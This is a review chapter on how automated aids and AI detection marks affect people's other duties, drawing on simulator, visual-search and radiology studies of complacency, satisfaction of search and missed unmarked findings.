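The chapter reviews earlier experiments on misses and false alarms by automated aids, mostly with simulated unmanned aircraft. In 2005, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues found that an aid that often missed events harmed the person's other task more than the automated one, because people spent time checking the display for events the aid had missed. False alarms mainly harmed the automated task. But in 2007, Dixon and colleagues found that false alarms harmed the other task at least as much as misses did, apparently because people lost trust in the aid and stopped relying on it even when it gave no alarm. Wickens and Dixon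 also pooled results from many experiments and estimated that an aid that is less than about 70% reliable is worse than no aid.

The Army laboratory then tried to settle the disagreement with a second gunner experiment. Twenty-four students used a belt that was right only 60% of the time. Its errors were all false alarms for one group and all misses for the other. Overall, neither type of error was worse for the robot task or the questions. When students drove the robot by remote control, they found more targets with the belt that raised false alarms. Students who rated their ability to control their attention as low did better at the robot task with false alarms, while those who rated it as high did better with misses. These subgroups were very small, so the finding needs repeating.

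Students in both groups did worse on the spoken questions than those who had used the perfect belt in the first experiment. This suggests that unreliable help relieves people less, though the two experiments used different students. Every run in the second experiment used a belt, so it cannot show whether a belt that is right 60% of the time is worse for the other duties than no belt.

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people did the tracking and fuel tasks by hand over four 30-minute sessions while a computer monitored the gauges and corrected most of the faults. People had to catch the faults it missed. For some, the computer's reliability stayed the same, and for others it switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, those with constant reliability were catching far fewer of the missed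 faults than the others. When people had only the gauges to supervise, they caught the faults very efficiently whatever the computer's reliability.

In 1992, Parasuraman and colleagues reported an early version of the experiment with 24 people. Sixteen gauge faults occurred every ten minutes, and the computer caught 14 of them at high reliability and 9 at low. After 40 minutes, people whose computer alternated between the two levels were catching more than 80% of the faults it missed. People whose computer stayed at one level were still doing much worse, and it made no difference whether it missed two faults or seven.

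These scores measure how well people monitored the machine, because the only faults they could catch were those it had failed to correct. The adjacent duties were tracking and fuel management, and in the 1992 version people did them equally well whether reliability was constant or variable. Both groups had automation, so this comparison can't show whether automation itself affected the adjacent duties. Testing that requires a comparison with people who watched the gauges themselves. The first experiment in the same report included this comparison, and relief from the gauges improved tracking. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* finds that complacency in supervising automation affects experts as well as beginners and that simple practice doesn't cure it.

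### What pilots think about when the automation flies

In *Thoughts in Flight*, Casner and Schooler (2014) asked pilots what they did with the attention they saved, which can't be learned from scores that measure only whether a duty suffered. Eighteen Boeing 747-400 pilots, averaging more than 11,000 flying hours, flew an arrival into New York in a simulator. They had to pass two points at set altitudes, one of them also at a set speed. Each pilot could use a higher level of automation, which planned and flew the descent, or a lower level, in which the pilot planned the descent and selected each altitude.

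Every two minutes, an experimenter asked whether the pilot was thinking about the task at hand, something else about the flight such as planning ahead, or something unrelated. The 18 pilots gave 144 answers in all.

| Situation when asked | Answers | Task at hand | Other thoughts about the flight | Unrelated thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower automation | 24 | 50% | 29% | 21% |
| Higher automation | 120 | 27% | 56% | 18% |
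| Missing the altitude or speed target | 28 | 50% | 43% | 7% |
| Meeting the target | 116 | 26% | 53% | 21% |
| Hands on the automation controls | 43 | 47% | 51% | 2% |
| Hands off the automation controls | 101 | 24% | 52% | 25% |

With more automation, pilots thought less about the immediate task and more about the rest of the flight, as designers hope, and their minds did not wander more. Whichever level of automation was in use, mind-wandering increased when the flight was going to plan. It was most frequent when pilots were not operating the automation. This gives some support to mind-wandering accounts of underload, but it points to flights going to plan and pilots having little to do as the risk factors, rather than the level of automation.

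However, the comparison between levels is weak because pilots chose the level themselves and only 24 answers came from the lower one. A pilot might choose to manage a difficult descent by hand and would then naturally be thinking about the descent. The lower level was also highly automated, with the computer steering the route from point to point, so the experiment does not show what pilots think about when they fly manually.

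A pilot who is planning ahead may still miss a warning light or another aircraft. Casner and Schooler did not test pilots' awareness of their surroundings, because they worried that this would reveal the study's purpose and affect the answers. They add that some of the thoughts about the flight may have been about getting the automation to work. They also think pilots' minds almost certainly wander more on real flights, which are longer and less demanding than a short arrival with an experimenter in the cockpit.

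### From the simulator to the job

These experiments differ most from real work in how often events occur. Hancock's pilots had two light or gauge faults a minute, but the Jubilee line has only a few falls onto the track each year. A person who expects a fault every 30 seconds has good reason to keep looking, while a train operator may never see anyone on the rails in an entire career. Hancock set the target rate at one a minute as a compromise between realism and having enough events to measure, and he acknowledges that real targets are much rarer.

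The sessions were also short. Hancock's five trials lasted 24 minutes in total, and no stretch of automation in the 1992 cycling experiment lasted longer than ten minutes, so people had little time to get bored or form habits. Parasuraman and colleagues left open whether the gains they found would last through longer periods of automation. Short sessions with frequent events are a fair test of the theory of freed capacity, but they barely test underload. Performance on the adjacent duties mostly held steady or improved, yet for this reason the results are weak evidence about a long, quiet shift.

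Participants in these experiments knew that someone was scoring them. The experimenters had told them which tasks to do, and often that the automation might fail. Under these conditions, people are likely to put the attention that automation frees into the remaining tasks, because they have nothing else to do and know they are being scored.

The students in many of these experiments may also have had more to gain from automation than experienced workers. Hancock notes that his pilots showed fewer significant changes than undergraduates had in earlier studies, and he warns that some of what researchers believe about automation may come from temporary effects in people new to the task. However, his pilots made so few errors on the lights and gauges that neither a benefit nor a harm could show up as a change in misses.

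Finally, the experimenters added no targets or gauges when the computer took over either task. People could keep all the time this saved, so the gains in tracking and in the carbon dioxide log may not carry over to jobs where output rises.

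## Search experiments: what people miss when a machine marks some targets

The tank gunners in the Army experiment reported fewer civilians when a belt pointed them to enemy soldiers, but they also had to control a robot and answer questions. Search experiments remove most of these extra tasks, which makes it easier to see how help with one search affects another. A person looks through a scene or an image for certain objects, with or without marks from a machine, and the researchers count what the person finds.

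Marking a target can make search much faster and more accurate. In *Visual Search in Augmented Reality*, Warden, Wickens and colleagues had 25 people wear a headset that draws images over the real world and look around a room for one of 32 objects made of toy bricks. With an arrow pointing to the object, people took 4.9 seconds on average and had an error rate of 7.3%, compared with 10.2 seconds and 18.8% without help.

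A simple model explains how a cue saves time and what it might cost. Warden (2024), in *Enhancing Visual Search Performance*, describes a search in which a person inspects objects one at a time and stops at the target. If there are *N* other objects, each inspection takes *t* seconds and responding takes *a* seconds, the average search time is

*a* + *tN*/2,

because the person inspects about half the objects before reaching the target. A perfect cue cuts this to *a* + *t*, because only one object needs inspecting.

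Suppose the room also contains a second object worth finding, which no cue marks. Without a cue, someone who searches in random order has a 50% chance of finding it before the target. With a perfect cue, they have almost no chance of finding it unless they keep looking after they find the target. The theory of lost side benefits predicts this kind of loss, but here its size depends on when people stop searching. People who always inspect everything will find the second object with or without a cue.

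### Two kinds of unmarked target

An unmarked target can be a *machine miss*, such as a nodule that a nodule detector missed, or a *never-cued target*, such as a broken rib in the same scan. Only the search for never-cued targets is strictly an adjacent duty.

Improving a detector reduces the number of targets it misses, but not the number of targets it was never designed to mark. Suppose 1,000 scans contain 100 nodules and 20 broken ribs. A nodule detector that marks 75 of the nodules leaves 25 for the radiologist to find unaided, and one that marks 95 leaves 5. With either detector, the radiologist must find all 20 broken ribs unaided. Spending less time on the unmarked parts of a scan as the detector improves therefore makes sense for finding nodules, but not for finding broken ribs.

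### When people stop looking

Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe (2012), in *When and why might a computer-aided detection (CAD) system interfere with visual search?*, tested what happens when a machine misses some targets. They tracked the eyes of 47 untrained observers as they looked for targets in visual noise. For some observers, an imitation of the software that radiologists use marked 75% of the targets and wrongly marked 10% of the distractors.

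In the first experiment, the marks showed where a target might be. Observers did better overall with the marks, but they missed unmarked targets more often than they missed equivalent targets without the aid. In the second experiment, the aid gave information about what an item was, rather than where to look. It did not make observers miss more unmarked targets, but it did not improve their overall performance either.

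A mark that shows a location gives people a reason to skip the rest of the image, while information about an item's identity is useful only once they have found the item, which may explain the different results. However, *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* points out that Drew and colleagues compared each kind of aid with no aid, but never with the other kind. In both experiments, observers also looked at less of the image when they had the aid, so searching less does not always mean missing more.

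*Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search* (Moher, Delos Reyes and Drew, 2024) examined whether the loss depends on how reliable the marks are. The analysis included 163 people, nearly all of whom took part online. Each image showed twelve letters behind noise that resembled breast tissue, and people had to say whether there was a T among the Ls. A third of the images contained a T.

One group saw no marks. The other two groups saw a red circle on every image that contained a T. The circle surrounded the T 75% of the time for one group and 25% of the time for the other, and otherwise surrounded an L. Half of the images without a T also had a circle around an L.

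| Result | No circles | Circle on the T 25% of the time | Circle on the T 75% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ts found when the circle surrounded the T | No circle: 63% | 84% | 89% |
| Ts found when the circle surrounded an L | No circle: 63% | 62% | 42% |
| All Ts found | 63% | 67% | 78% |
| Time to answer correctly that there was no T, when a circle surrounded an L | Same images without circles: 4.4 s | 4.5 s | 3.3 s |

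The more reliable circles helped overall. For every 100 Ts, people found about 20 more of the 75 with a circle and about 5 fewer of the 25 without one. They also gave up sooner when there was no T, even on images without a circle, which suggests that they had adopted a quicker style of search in general. People with the less reliable circles found circled Ts faster than the group without circles, but they kept searching when the circled letter was an L.

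Giving up early was partly reasonable. When the circle surrounded an L, the chance of a T elsewhere was 20% with the more reliable circles and 43% with the less reliable ones. Participants weren't told these figures, which follow from the experiment's design, but on average they guessed 23% and 37%. (Moher and colleagues give the correct answers as 12.5% and 37.5%, but these are shares of all images with a circle, including those where it surrounded the T.) People with the more reliable circles therefore had fewer Ts left to find, but they could have found more of them by spending about another second on each image, as the other groups did.

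The same excuse does not apply to a type of target the machine never marks, because a detector's record on nodules gives no information about whether a rib is broken. If people decide when to stop searching the whole image, rather than separately for each type of target, a good nodule detector could lead them to stop before they have checked the ribs. Moher and colleagues did not test this, since Ts were the only targets.

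### A first look before the marks appear

People might avoid ending their search early if they had to search the image before seeing any marks. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* notes that the US Food and Drug Administration requires this of radiologists who use detection software. But people who know a machine check will follow may search less carefully on the first look.

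In *Is there a safety-net effect with computer-aided detection (CAD)?*, Du-Crow, Warren and colleagues (2019) asked 52 people without medical expertise to search 100 synthetic images for clusters of tiny specks, like the calcium deposits that can be a sign of breast cancer. They searched once with no aid and once knowing that the computer's marks would appear after their first look. Eye tracking, which worked for 48 of them, showed that they covered less of the image in the first look when they knew marks would follow.

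Participants found more of the targets that the software then marked, and the number of unmarked targets they found did not reliably differ. So the first look was less thorough, but with no measurable loss in targets found. Participants could search the image again after the marks appeared, which may have made up for some of what they had skipped. The experiment could also have missed a small loss. Like Drew and colleagues, Du-Crow and colleagues used only targets that the software was meant to find.

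### A nuclear device beside a tank

Yeh, Wickens and Seagull (1998), in *Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues*, included a target that was never cued but mattered more than the cued ones. The 16 participants were eight Army personnel, mostly from a university officer-training programme, and eight civilian students and staff. They sat in a room with hilly terrain projected on three walls and played scouts looking for tanks, soldiers and land mines. Special glasses imitated a helmet display, on which an arrow pointed towards every tank and half of the mines, but never towards a soldier. When the target came into view, a frame replaced the arrow. The cues were always correct.

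On one trial in ten, a nuclear device was also present, always within 15 degrees of a tank or a soldier. No cue marked it. The researchers told participants that reporting it took priority over everything else, and they made it contrast more strongly with the background than the other targets did.

Cues helped people find mines much faster without making them less accurate. People found nearly all the tanks and soldiers, but they missed the nuclear device 28% of the time when it was near an uncued soldier and 47% of the time when it was near a cued tank.

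The cue may not account for all of that difference. Participants could report only one object per trial, so reporting the tank ended the search. Soldiers took longer to find, which gave participants more time to come across the device. A real scout can report a tank and carry on looking, so the loss might be smaller outside the experiment. The tanks also always had cues and the soldiers never did, so something about the tanks themselves may have drawn attention away from the device. Placing the device near mines, which had cues only half the time, would have better isolated the cue's effect.

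Even without a cue nearby, people missed more than a quarter of the nuclear devices but hardly any of the soldiers. The devices' rarity is a likely reason. Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017) note that people typically miss about 5% of targets that appear half the time, and far more when targets are rare. An experiment that counts the rare targets people miss with a machine's help will therefore exaggerate the machine's effect, unless it compares them with people who search for the same targets without the machine.

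As another adjacent duty, the participants had to press a button whenever a growing bar on the display passed a marker. They did this equally well with both display designs, but Yeh and colleagues suspect the task was too easy to show any effect.

The design of the display made some difference to the search. For half the participants, the frame sat over the target and the compass scale followed the horizon. The others saw the same information at fixed places on the display. The first group found more of the nuclear devices, but the difference was reliable only near soldiers, where there was no cue to follow, so more precise cues can't explain it. Yeh and colleagues suggest that symbols that move with the terrain help people attend to the display and the world together. The same design also made people less accurate at telling friend from foe and slower to report a target's compass direction.

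### Less reliable cues

*Effects of Cue Reliability, Realism, and Interactivity on Biases of Attention* (Yeh and Wickens, 2000) reports a later experiment in which 16 military personnel looked for camouflaged targets while matching the terrain to a map or description of it. The cues were either always right or right 75% of the time. The cues again helped people find expected targets and drew attention away from unexpected ones. But people found unexpected targets that appeared with a cued object more often when the cues were 75% reliable than when they were always right. *Attention and Trust Biases in the Design of Augmented Reality Displays* (Yeh, 2000) and *Display signaling in augmented reality* (2001) appear to report the same experiment, so they add little independent support.

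This agrees with Moher and colleagues' result for machine misses, but it seems to conflict with the experiments on several tasks at once, where unreliable aids tended to relieve people less. The difference may come from where each task makes people look. Checking for soldiers that the belt has missed takes a gunner's attention away from the robot, but a scout checking the terrain for targets that the arrow has missed is already looking where the nuclear device might be. Distrust of a machine may therefore help another duty that uses the same view and harm one that requires looking elsewhere.

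### Rare threats that appear once

*Cueing Induced Inattentional Blindness* (Nicoll, 2024), a thesis from Flinders University in Australia, describes three experiments with a video game in which people watched a scene and clicked on any threats they saw. Cues could mark the common threats but never the rare ones.

In the first experiment, everyone played both with and without cues, and rare threats appeared repeatedly. With cues, people did better on the common threats but tended to miss more of the rare ones, though the difference in rare threats missed was not reliable. In the second experiment, each person played under only one condition and met a rare threat only once. People with cues were more likely to miss it, even if the cues gave no useful information. The third experiment repeated the second in virtual reality. Informative cues again increased misses, but people with uninformative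 cues did about as well as those with none.

Warden and colleagues attribute the losses in Yeh's experiments to clutter, meaning that images drawn over a scene make small targets in it harder to detect. Clutter could explain why even useless cues did harm in Nicoll's second experiment, but not why only informative cues did harm in the third. In that experiment, people seem to have missed the rare threat because the cues were worth following.

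Nicoll's first experiment may have shown no reliable loss because people who had already seen a rare threat were expecting another. If so, the later experiments are a better guide to unexpected events, like a person falling onto a railway track. But the first experiment tested the same people with and without cues, while the later ones tested different people, so repeated threats may not explain the difference in results.

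Help from a machine does not always make people miss a one-off event. In Iani and Wickens's experiment, pilots with the tunnel display noticed the storm's change of direction more often than the other pilots. The tunnel made steering easier, whereas Nicoll's cues drew attention to particular characters in the scene people had to search.

Warden's dissertation tested never-cued targets in three more settings: a wide desktop screen, an augmented-reality headset and a moving virtual-reality scene. People looked for a routine target that was sometimes cued and a less expected, higher-priority target that was never cued. Cues made the search more efficient in all three experiments. Warden found signs that people with cues overlooked the high-priority target, but describes this only as a trend.

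Her cues were sometimes wrong, which might have reduced the loss, as it did for Yeh and Wickens. But people often followed the wrong cues, so they can't have been very wary of them. *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support* (Warden, Wickens and colleagues, 2023) also studied wrong cues, with 56 people searching among 48 objects, but it tested the monitoring duty and had no target that was never cued.

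Most participants in these experiments had little time to learn an invented search task. Moher and colleagues argue that radiologists search with the same basic abilities as untrained people, and in Yeh's first experiment Army personnel and civilians showed mostly the same effects. Neither point shows what happens when someone has a practised routine for covering the whole image. For example, a radiologist who always checks the ribs before closing a chest scan does not rely on noticing a fracture while looking for nodules.

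## Studies of radiologists reading images with computer help

Radiologists have practised routines for covering a whole image, and their work is close to the ideal test of an adjacent duty. Detection software usually looks for one or a few kinds of abnormality, while the radiologist must report everything that matters. *Diagnostic Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Chest Radiographs* lists findings that its software was not trained to detect, including an enlarged heart, a hiatal hernia (part of the stomach pushed up into the chest) and material left over from surgery. Researchers can also show a radiologist the same image with and without the software's marks.

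A group at the University of Iowa ran two of the few studies that score abnormalities the software does not look for.

### Nodule marks on chest X-rays

The Iowa group had long studied satisfaction of search, in which radiologists detect an abnormality less well when the image also contains another one. To test for it, researchers add an artificial lung nodule to a copy of an X-ray that shows, say, a broken rib. If radiologists detect the broken rib less well in the copy, the nodule is the cause. The name implies that a radiologist finds one abnormality, feels satisfied and stops looking, but the experiments don't measure satisfaction or stopping.

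In *Does Computer-Aided Diagnosis for Lung Tumors Change Satisfaction of Search* (2007), Berbaum, Caldwell and colleagues added computer marks to this design. Sixteen readers each saw 57 chest X-rays twice, once with an added nodule and once without. Half of the X-rays also showed some other abnormality. A mark pointed to every added nodule, and the marks were never wrong. Readers had to accept or reject the marked spot, then describe anything else abnormal and rate their confidence in it.

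The researchers scored these ratings by the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a reader rates a randomly chosen abnormal image higher than a randomly chosen normal one. A score of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For the other abnormalities, the area was 0.68 without a nodule and 0.65 with a marked nodule. With a marked nodule, readers would therefore pick out the abnormal image in about three fewer of every 100 such pairs.

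Every image with a mark also had a nodule, so that loss can't be attributed to the marks alone. Berbaum and colleagues therefore compared the results with an earlier experiment that had no marks. Readers with marks reported more of the nodules (49 against 43), but the loss for other abnormalities was about the same size in both experiments (*p* = 0.52). The marks did not cure satisfaction of search or clearly worsen it, though a comparison between separate experiments could easily miss a small effect in either direction.

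### Seeing an abnormality and reporting it

The marks may also have changed how willing readers were to call an image abnormal, which the area under the curve doesn't measure. A reader who becomes more reluctant will report fewer real abnormalities and raise fewer false alarms. The area can stay the same because the reader still distinguishes abnormal from normal images as well as before.

An illustration shows how much the threshold can matter. It assumes that a reader's suspicion follows two bell curves of equal width, one for normal images and one for abnormal images, with the second centred on a higher level of suspicion. The areas under the ROC curve come from the Iowa experiment, but the false alarm rates are invented.

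| Reader | Area under the curve | False alarms on normal images | Abnormalities reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual threshold | 0.68 | 20% | 43% |
| Less accurate, same threshold | 0.65 | 20% | 38% |
| Equally accurate, stricter threshold | 0.68 | 10% | 27% |

The fall in accuracy makes readers miss about five more of every 100 abnormalities. If their accuracy stays the same but they adopt a stricter threshold that halves the false alarms, they miss about 16 more of every 100.

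In the 2007 experiment, readers with marks used a stricter threshold for the other abnormalities than readers in the earlier studies. The difference was just short of significance at the 5% level (*p* = 0.052). Berbaum and colleagues suggested that readers with marks might have searched less for anything else.

Their later work makes that explanation less certain. In *Satisfaction of Search in Chest Radiography 2015*, Berbaum, Krupinski and colleagues (2015) had 20 radiologists read 64 chest X-rays with and without an added nodule, this time without any marks. The nodule did not change how accurately the radiologists detected other abnormalities, but it made them more reluctant to report those abnormalities. They spent just as long on the images with a nodule, so they had probably not cut their search short. When the researchers reanalysed their early studies, they found the same reluctance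 alongside the known loss of accuracy. They do not know why the loss of accuracy has disappeared, but suggest that changes in training and practice may be the reason.

Radiologists can therefore become stricter about what they report without showing any sign of searching less. A patient with an unreported fracture is no better off if the radiologist saw it and chose not to mention it. Studies of adjacent duties need to count what radiologists report as well as measure how well they distinguish abnormal images from normal ones.

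### Nodule marks on CT scans

The second Iowa study, *Multiple diagnostic task performance in CT examination of the chest* (Schartz, Berbaum and colleagues, 2013), found no harm to the radiologists' other work. It used 51 chest CT scans, 24 with subtle nodules and 27 without. The readers were 15 residents and fellows, doctors still training in radiology or one of its specialties.

In the first experiment, readers saw the scans with and without other abnormalities, mixed together. The researchers reversed the usual question and asked whether the other abnormalities made readers worse at finding nodules. The abnormalities had no such effect, possibly because readers were already finding so few nodules that their detection rate could not fall much further.

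Readers then came back for two more sessions. In one, they saw the scans with other abnormalities again, this time with simulated computer marks on the nodules. They detected nodules much more accurately, and they detected the other abnormalities sooner and no less accurately. The theory of freed capacity predicts this gain in speed, since a reader who doesn't have to hunt for faint nodules can get to the rest of the scan earlier.

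The other session had no marks and no scans with other abnormalities, so readers had only nodules to look for. They again detected nodules much better than in the first experiment. Readers had evidently been dividing their attention between nodules and other abnormalities, and either marks or a narrower task could improve their detection of nodules.

This is the more encouraging result of the two studies, but practice may explain part of it. Readers had already seen the scans before the session with marks, and that familiarity could have hidden a small loss in detecting the other abnormalities. The type of image could also help explain why the results differ. A CT scan has many slices in which a subtle nodule may appear, so marks save more searching than they do on an X-ray, which a reader can take in at a glance. Neither study used a real detector, which would have placed some false marks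 and missed some nodules.

### When the software misses a cancer

Researchers have studied lesions of the kind the software should have marked much more. Finding these lesions is part of monitoring the software, but the studies still show whether experienced radiologists keep searching the unmarked parts of an image.

Zheng and colleagues (2001), in *Soft-Copy Mammographic Readings with Different Computer-assisted Detection Cuing Environments*, had seven radiologists read digitised mammograms without marks and with marks of varying quality. The most accurate marks improved their performance, but with less accurate marks they missed more abnormalities in unmarked areas. In Moher and colleagues' letter search, by contrast, the more reliable circles made people miss unmarked targets. Some of Zheng's poorer sets of marks also included more false marks, and checking those may have left the radiologists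 with too little attention for the rest of the image.

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) found a much larger loss in *Automation bias in action*. They tested ten readers from the English breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers assessed 60 cases without AI and again six weeks later with a commercial AI product, while a camera tracked their eyes. The researchers chose the cases so that the AI would often be wrong. It missed the cancer in 14 cases and marked 14 cases that had no cancer.

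On the 14 cancers the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% unaided to 39% with AI. These cancers were not especially hard to see, since the same readers had caught most of them unaided six weeks earlier. If seeing the cases a second time had any effect, it should have improved their results.

Eye tracking showed that readers looked around slightly less when the AI had missed a cancer, making 0.44 fixations a second compared with 0.47, or about one fewer over a 25-second reading. Pesapane argues in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that this narrower visual search explains the loss. The difference could matter if the missing fixation would have landed on the cancer, but an average over the whole image cannot show that.

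A stricter threshold for recall could explain part of the loss. In the 14 cancer-free cases that the AI had marked, readers correctly cleared 39% with AI and 21% without it. They were less inclined to recall women with AI, even when it had marked something as suspicious. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram with three AI marks, which had suspicion scores of 10, 35 and 35 out of 100. Six of the ten readers marked something for recall without AI, but only two did so with it. The low scores may have reassured them, and readers may have been similarly reassured when the AI left a cancer unmarked.

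The AI missed 14 of the 40 cancers in this set, far more than a good product would miss in practice. If it missed 10 of every 100, and readers' sensitivity on those 10 fell by 32 percentage points, readers would miss about three more cancers. To make up for that, their sensitivity on the 90 cancers the AI marked would have to rise by 3.6 points. With the study's own mix of cases, it would have to rise by 17 points. The result is therefore compatible with AI helping overall. Pesapane notes that a study published a week later found that AI raised general radiologists' cancer detection towards that of breast specialists.

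The readers in Taib's study had little experience of working with AI. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, quotes an editorial by the radiologist Paola Clauser, who warns that radiologists used to a good system may not notice when its performance changes after a software update. With more experience, radiologists could also learn which cancers the system tends to miss, but Taib's study can't show which effect would be larger.

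### Lesions that radiologists found without a mark

Radiologists in ordinary practice catch many of the lesions that AI misses. *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* compared several AI services with radiologists who could see the services' results while checking head scans for bleeding. The AI missed 45 bleeds and the radiologists missed 12, so the radiologists must have found at least 33 that the AI had not. They raised 4 false alarms, compared with 293 by the AI.

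*External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, a study of children with brittle bones, looked at cases in which at least five radiologists disagreed with the AI. The radiologists were right in 76 of 86 cases, including 52 in which they had reported a fracture that the AI missed. By design, this count excludes any fracture that both the AI and most of the radiologists missed.

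*The AI implementation gap in trauma radiography*, in which radiologists could consult AI when they chose, has a similar gap. The radiologists found 37 fractures that the AI had missed, and the AI found 57 that they had missed. The study's sensitivity figures imply that none of the 567 fractures was missed by both. There may have been no such fractures, but the researchers probably had no way to identify them, and they are the ones a radiologist who relied too much on the AI would miss.

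None of these three comparisons shows how many of the AI's misses the radiologists would have caught without seeing its results. *Automation bias in action* found the loss by measuring this.

*Assessing workflow impact and clinical utility of AI-assisted brain aneurysm detection* (2025) reports less encouraging results from two readers who looked for aneurysms (bulges in arteries) on brain scans. It describes a "strong" satisfaction of search effect. The senior reader found 87% of the aneurysms with or without AI, and the junior reader's rise from 78% to 85% with AI was not statistically significant. The readers may have found more of the aneurysms that the AI marked but missed more of the unmarked ones, offsetting the gain, though two readers are too few to support much of a conclusion.

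In *Improved Efficiency and Lesion Detection in Small Bowel Capsule Endoscopy*, doctors reviewed images from a swallowed camera. They missed 18 of 1,550 lesions with AI and 211 without it. But the AI had flagged every lesion they recorded while using it. Finding lesions the AI could not detect would have depended on the doctors' own search, and these results give no evidence that they made one.

### Looking at less of the breast

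Eye tracking should show whether marks make radiologists search less. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, Gommers, Verboom and colleagues tested 12 breast radiologists on mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had cancer. The radiologists read each case with and without AI.

| Measure | Without AI | With AI | Statistically reliable? |
|---|---|---|---|
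| Area under the ROC curve | 0.93 | 0.97 | Yes |
| Cancers caught | 81.7% | 87.2% | No (*p* = 0.06) |
| Healthy women cleared | 89.0% | 91.1% | No |
| Reading time | 29.4 s | 30.8 s | No |
| Share of the breast looked at | 11.1% | 9.5% | Yes |
| Time looking at the lesion | 4.4 s | 5.4 s | Yes |

A part of the breast counts as looked at if it lies within 2.5 degrees of a point where the radiologist's eyes rested. Without AI, the radiologists looked at only 11.1% of the breast but caught more than 80% of cancers, so they must take in a good deal through peripheral vision. With AI, they looked at about a seventh less of the breast and spent the time on suspicious areas.

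Gommers and colleagues call this a more efficient search, and the evidence supports them for breast cancer, since accuracy rose and reading time hardly changed. In the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025), Gommers says that low AI scores probably reassured radiologists and let them move faster through clearly normal cases, while high scores made them look again. That is a sensible way to look for cancer if the scores are accurate, but not for abnormalities that the AI doesn't assess.

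The tendency to look at less of the image may also be specific to mammograms. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026) had three radiologists look for nodules on 180 chest X-rays with and without boxes drawn around suspicious spots. On images with a correctly marked nodule, the boxes increased the share of the lungs they looked at by 10.5 percentage points and their reading time by 4.9 seconds. They found the nodule sooner, then checked the rest of the lungs.

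However, the radiologists always saw the boxes in the first session, so some of the difference may be because they read familiar images faster in the second. They were also told to assess only the lungs, so they had no related duty to neglect.

The same experiment shows that how much of the lungs radiologists cover is a poor guide to what they miss. Twelve of the X-rays had a nodule but no box. One radiologist found 8 of these nodules in the session without boxes but only 2 in the session with them. The other two found slightly more in the session with boxes (8 rather than 7, and 7 rather than 5). The first radiologist had also covered more of the lungs when boxes were present, at least on the correctly marked images, and worked much faster than the others, accepting 99% of the correct boxes. An average for the group would have hidden that radiologist's serious problem.

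To find out whether searching less of the image does harm, researchers would have to put abnormalities that the AI never marks into the areas radiologists now skip, then compare how many of them radiologists report with and without AI. In a mammogram, such an abnormality might be a swollen lymph node near the armpit. If radiologists reported just as many with AI, the narrower search would be efficient. If they reported fewer, researchers would have to judge whether the extra cancers found with AI justified the misses.

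Such a study would have to be large. According to Diagnostic Imaging (2025), the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe, commenting on Gommers's study, assumed that about 0.4% of women in a North American screening population have the disease. At that rate, catching 5.5 percentage points more of the cancers would mean finding about 0.22 more per 1,000 women. Suppose that 8 women in 1,000 had some other important abnormality, and that radiologists normally reported 80% of these abnormalities. If that rate fell by 2.75 points, the extra abnormalities missed would equal the extra cancers caught with AI. Detecting a fall of that size would take roughly 3,500 readings of such abnormalities in each condition, if the readings are treated as independent. Gommers and colleagues had 900 readings of cancers in each condition.

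Wolfe also mentions that rarity affects search. Half of the women in Gommers's study had cancer, so the radiologists had good reason to search every image carefully, with or without AI.

### Incidental findings and narrow tasks

Radiologists overlook abnormalities outside their main task even without software. *Evaluation of AI-based detection of incidental pulmonary emboli in cardiac CT angiography* examined heart scans that happened to show blood clots in the lungs. Radiologists had missed 10 of the 22 clots in their original reports, all in the smaller arteries. An AI tool built to find such clots detected all 22, though the researchers had not fully checked the scans it called clear. Software can evidently help with a duty outside the main task if someone builds it for that purpose.

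What radiologists believe their task to be can greatly affect what they notice. Lauren Williams, a psychologist then at the University of Utah, led a study in which 50 physicians read chest CT scans for signs of lung cancer. One scan also showed a sizable breast mass and an abnormal lymph node. Two-thirds of the physicians missed the mass and one-third missed the node, according to Radiology Business' *‘Inattentional blindness’ may cause radiologists to miss obvious abnormalities in diagnostic images*, and experience did not seem to protect them. In a second experiment, radiologists had to report a broader range of abnormalities, and only 3% missed the mass and 10% missed the node, according to Radiology Today.

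That difference is far larger than any effect of nodule marks in the Iowa experiments, where readers had to report whatever they found. Marks may therefore do little harm as long as radiologists still see the whole image as their job. They would become dangerous if years of working with a nodule detector led radiologists or their employers to treat a chest scan as mainly a check for nodules. An experiment of two or three sessions is too short to test this.

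A narrow task also has advantages. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) describes an MRI study in which radiologists doing a routine reading missed the lesions in 21 of 60 patients. Two radiologists who knew which kind of lesion to look for found at least one lesion in an average of 55.5 of the 60 patients. Williams told Imaging Technology News (2020) that focused attention probably helps when the abnormality is what the radiologist expects. She suggested a general look at the scan before the focused search, or a checklist of commonly missed findings.

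Hults and colleagues doubt that inattentional blindness accounts for all the errors that researchers attribute to it. They use the term only when the object is fully visible and completely unexpected, and the person could do the main task without noticing it. A radiologist who knows to report anything unusual is dividing attention between expected tasks, so a miss may have another cause, such as the rarity of the finding. Most of the 14 articles they reviewed did not establish whether inattentional blindness was the cause. The distinction affects the choice of remedy. They argue that selecting or training attentive people might reduce misses of things those people half expect, but might not help with something truly unexpected.

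### Findings outside the tool's list in recent research

Few studies from 2025 and 2026, if any, repeat the Iowa group's test with modern AI by having radiologists read images with and without a tool and scoring the findings that the tool does not cover. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, a 2026 meta-analysis of CT studies, concludes that AI helps radiologists find more lung nodules, but its pooled results cover only nodules. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026) notes that most studies evaluate the algorithm without a radiologist.

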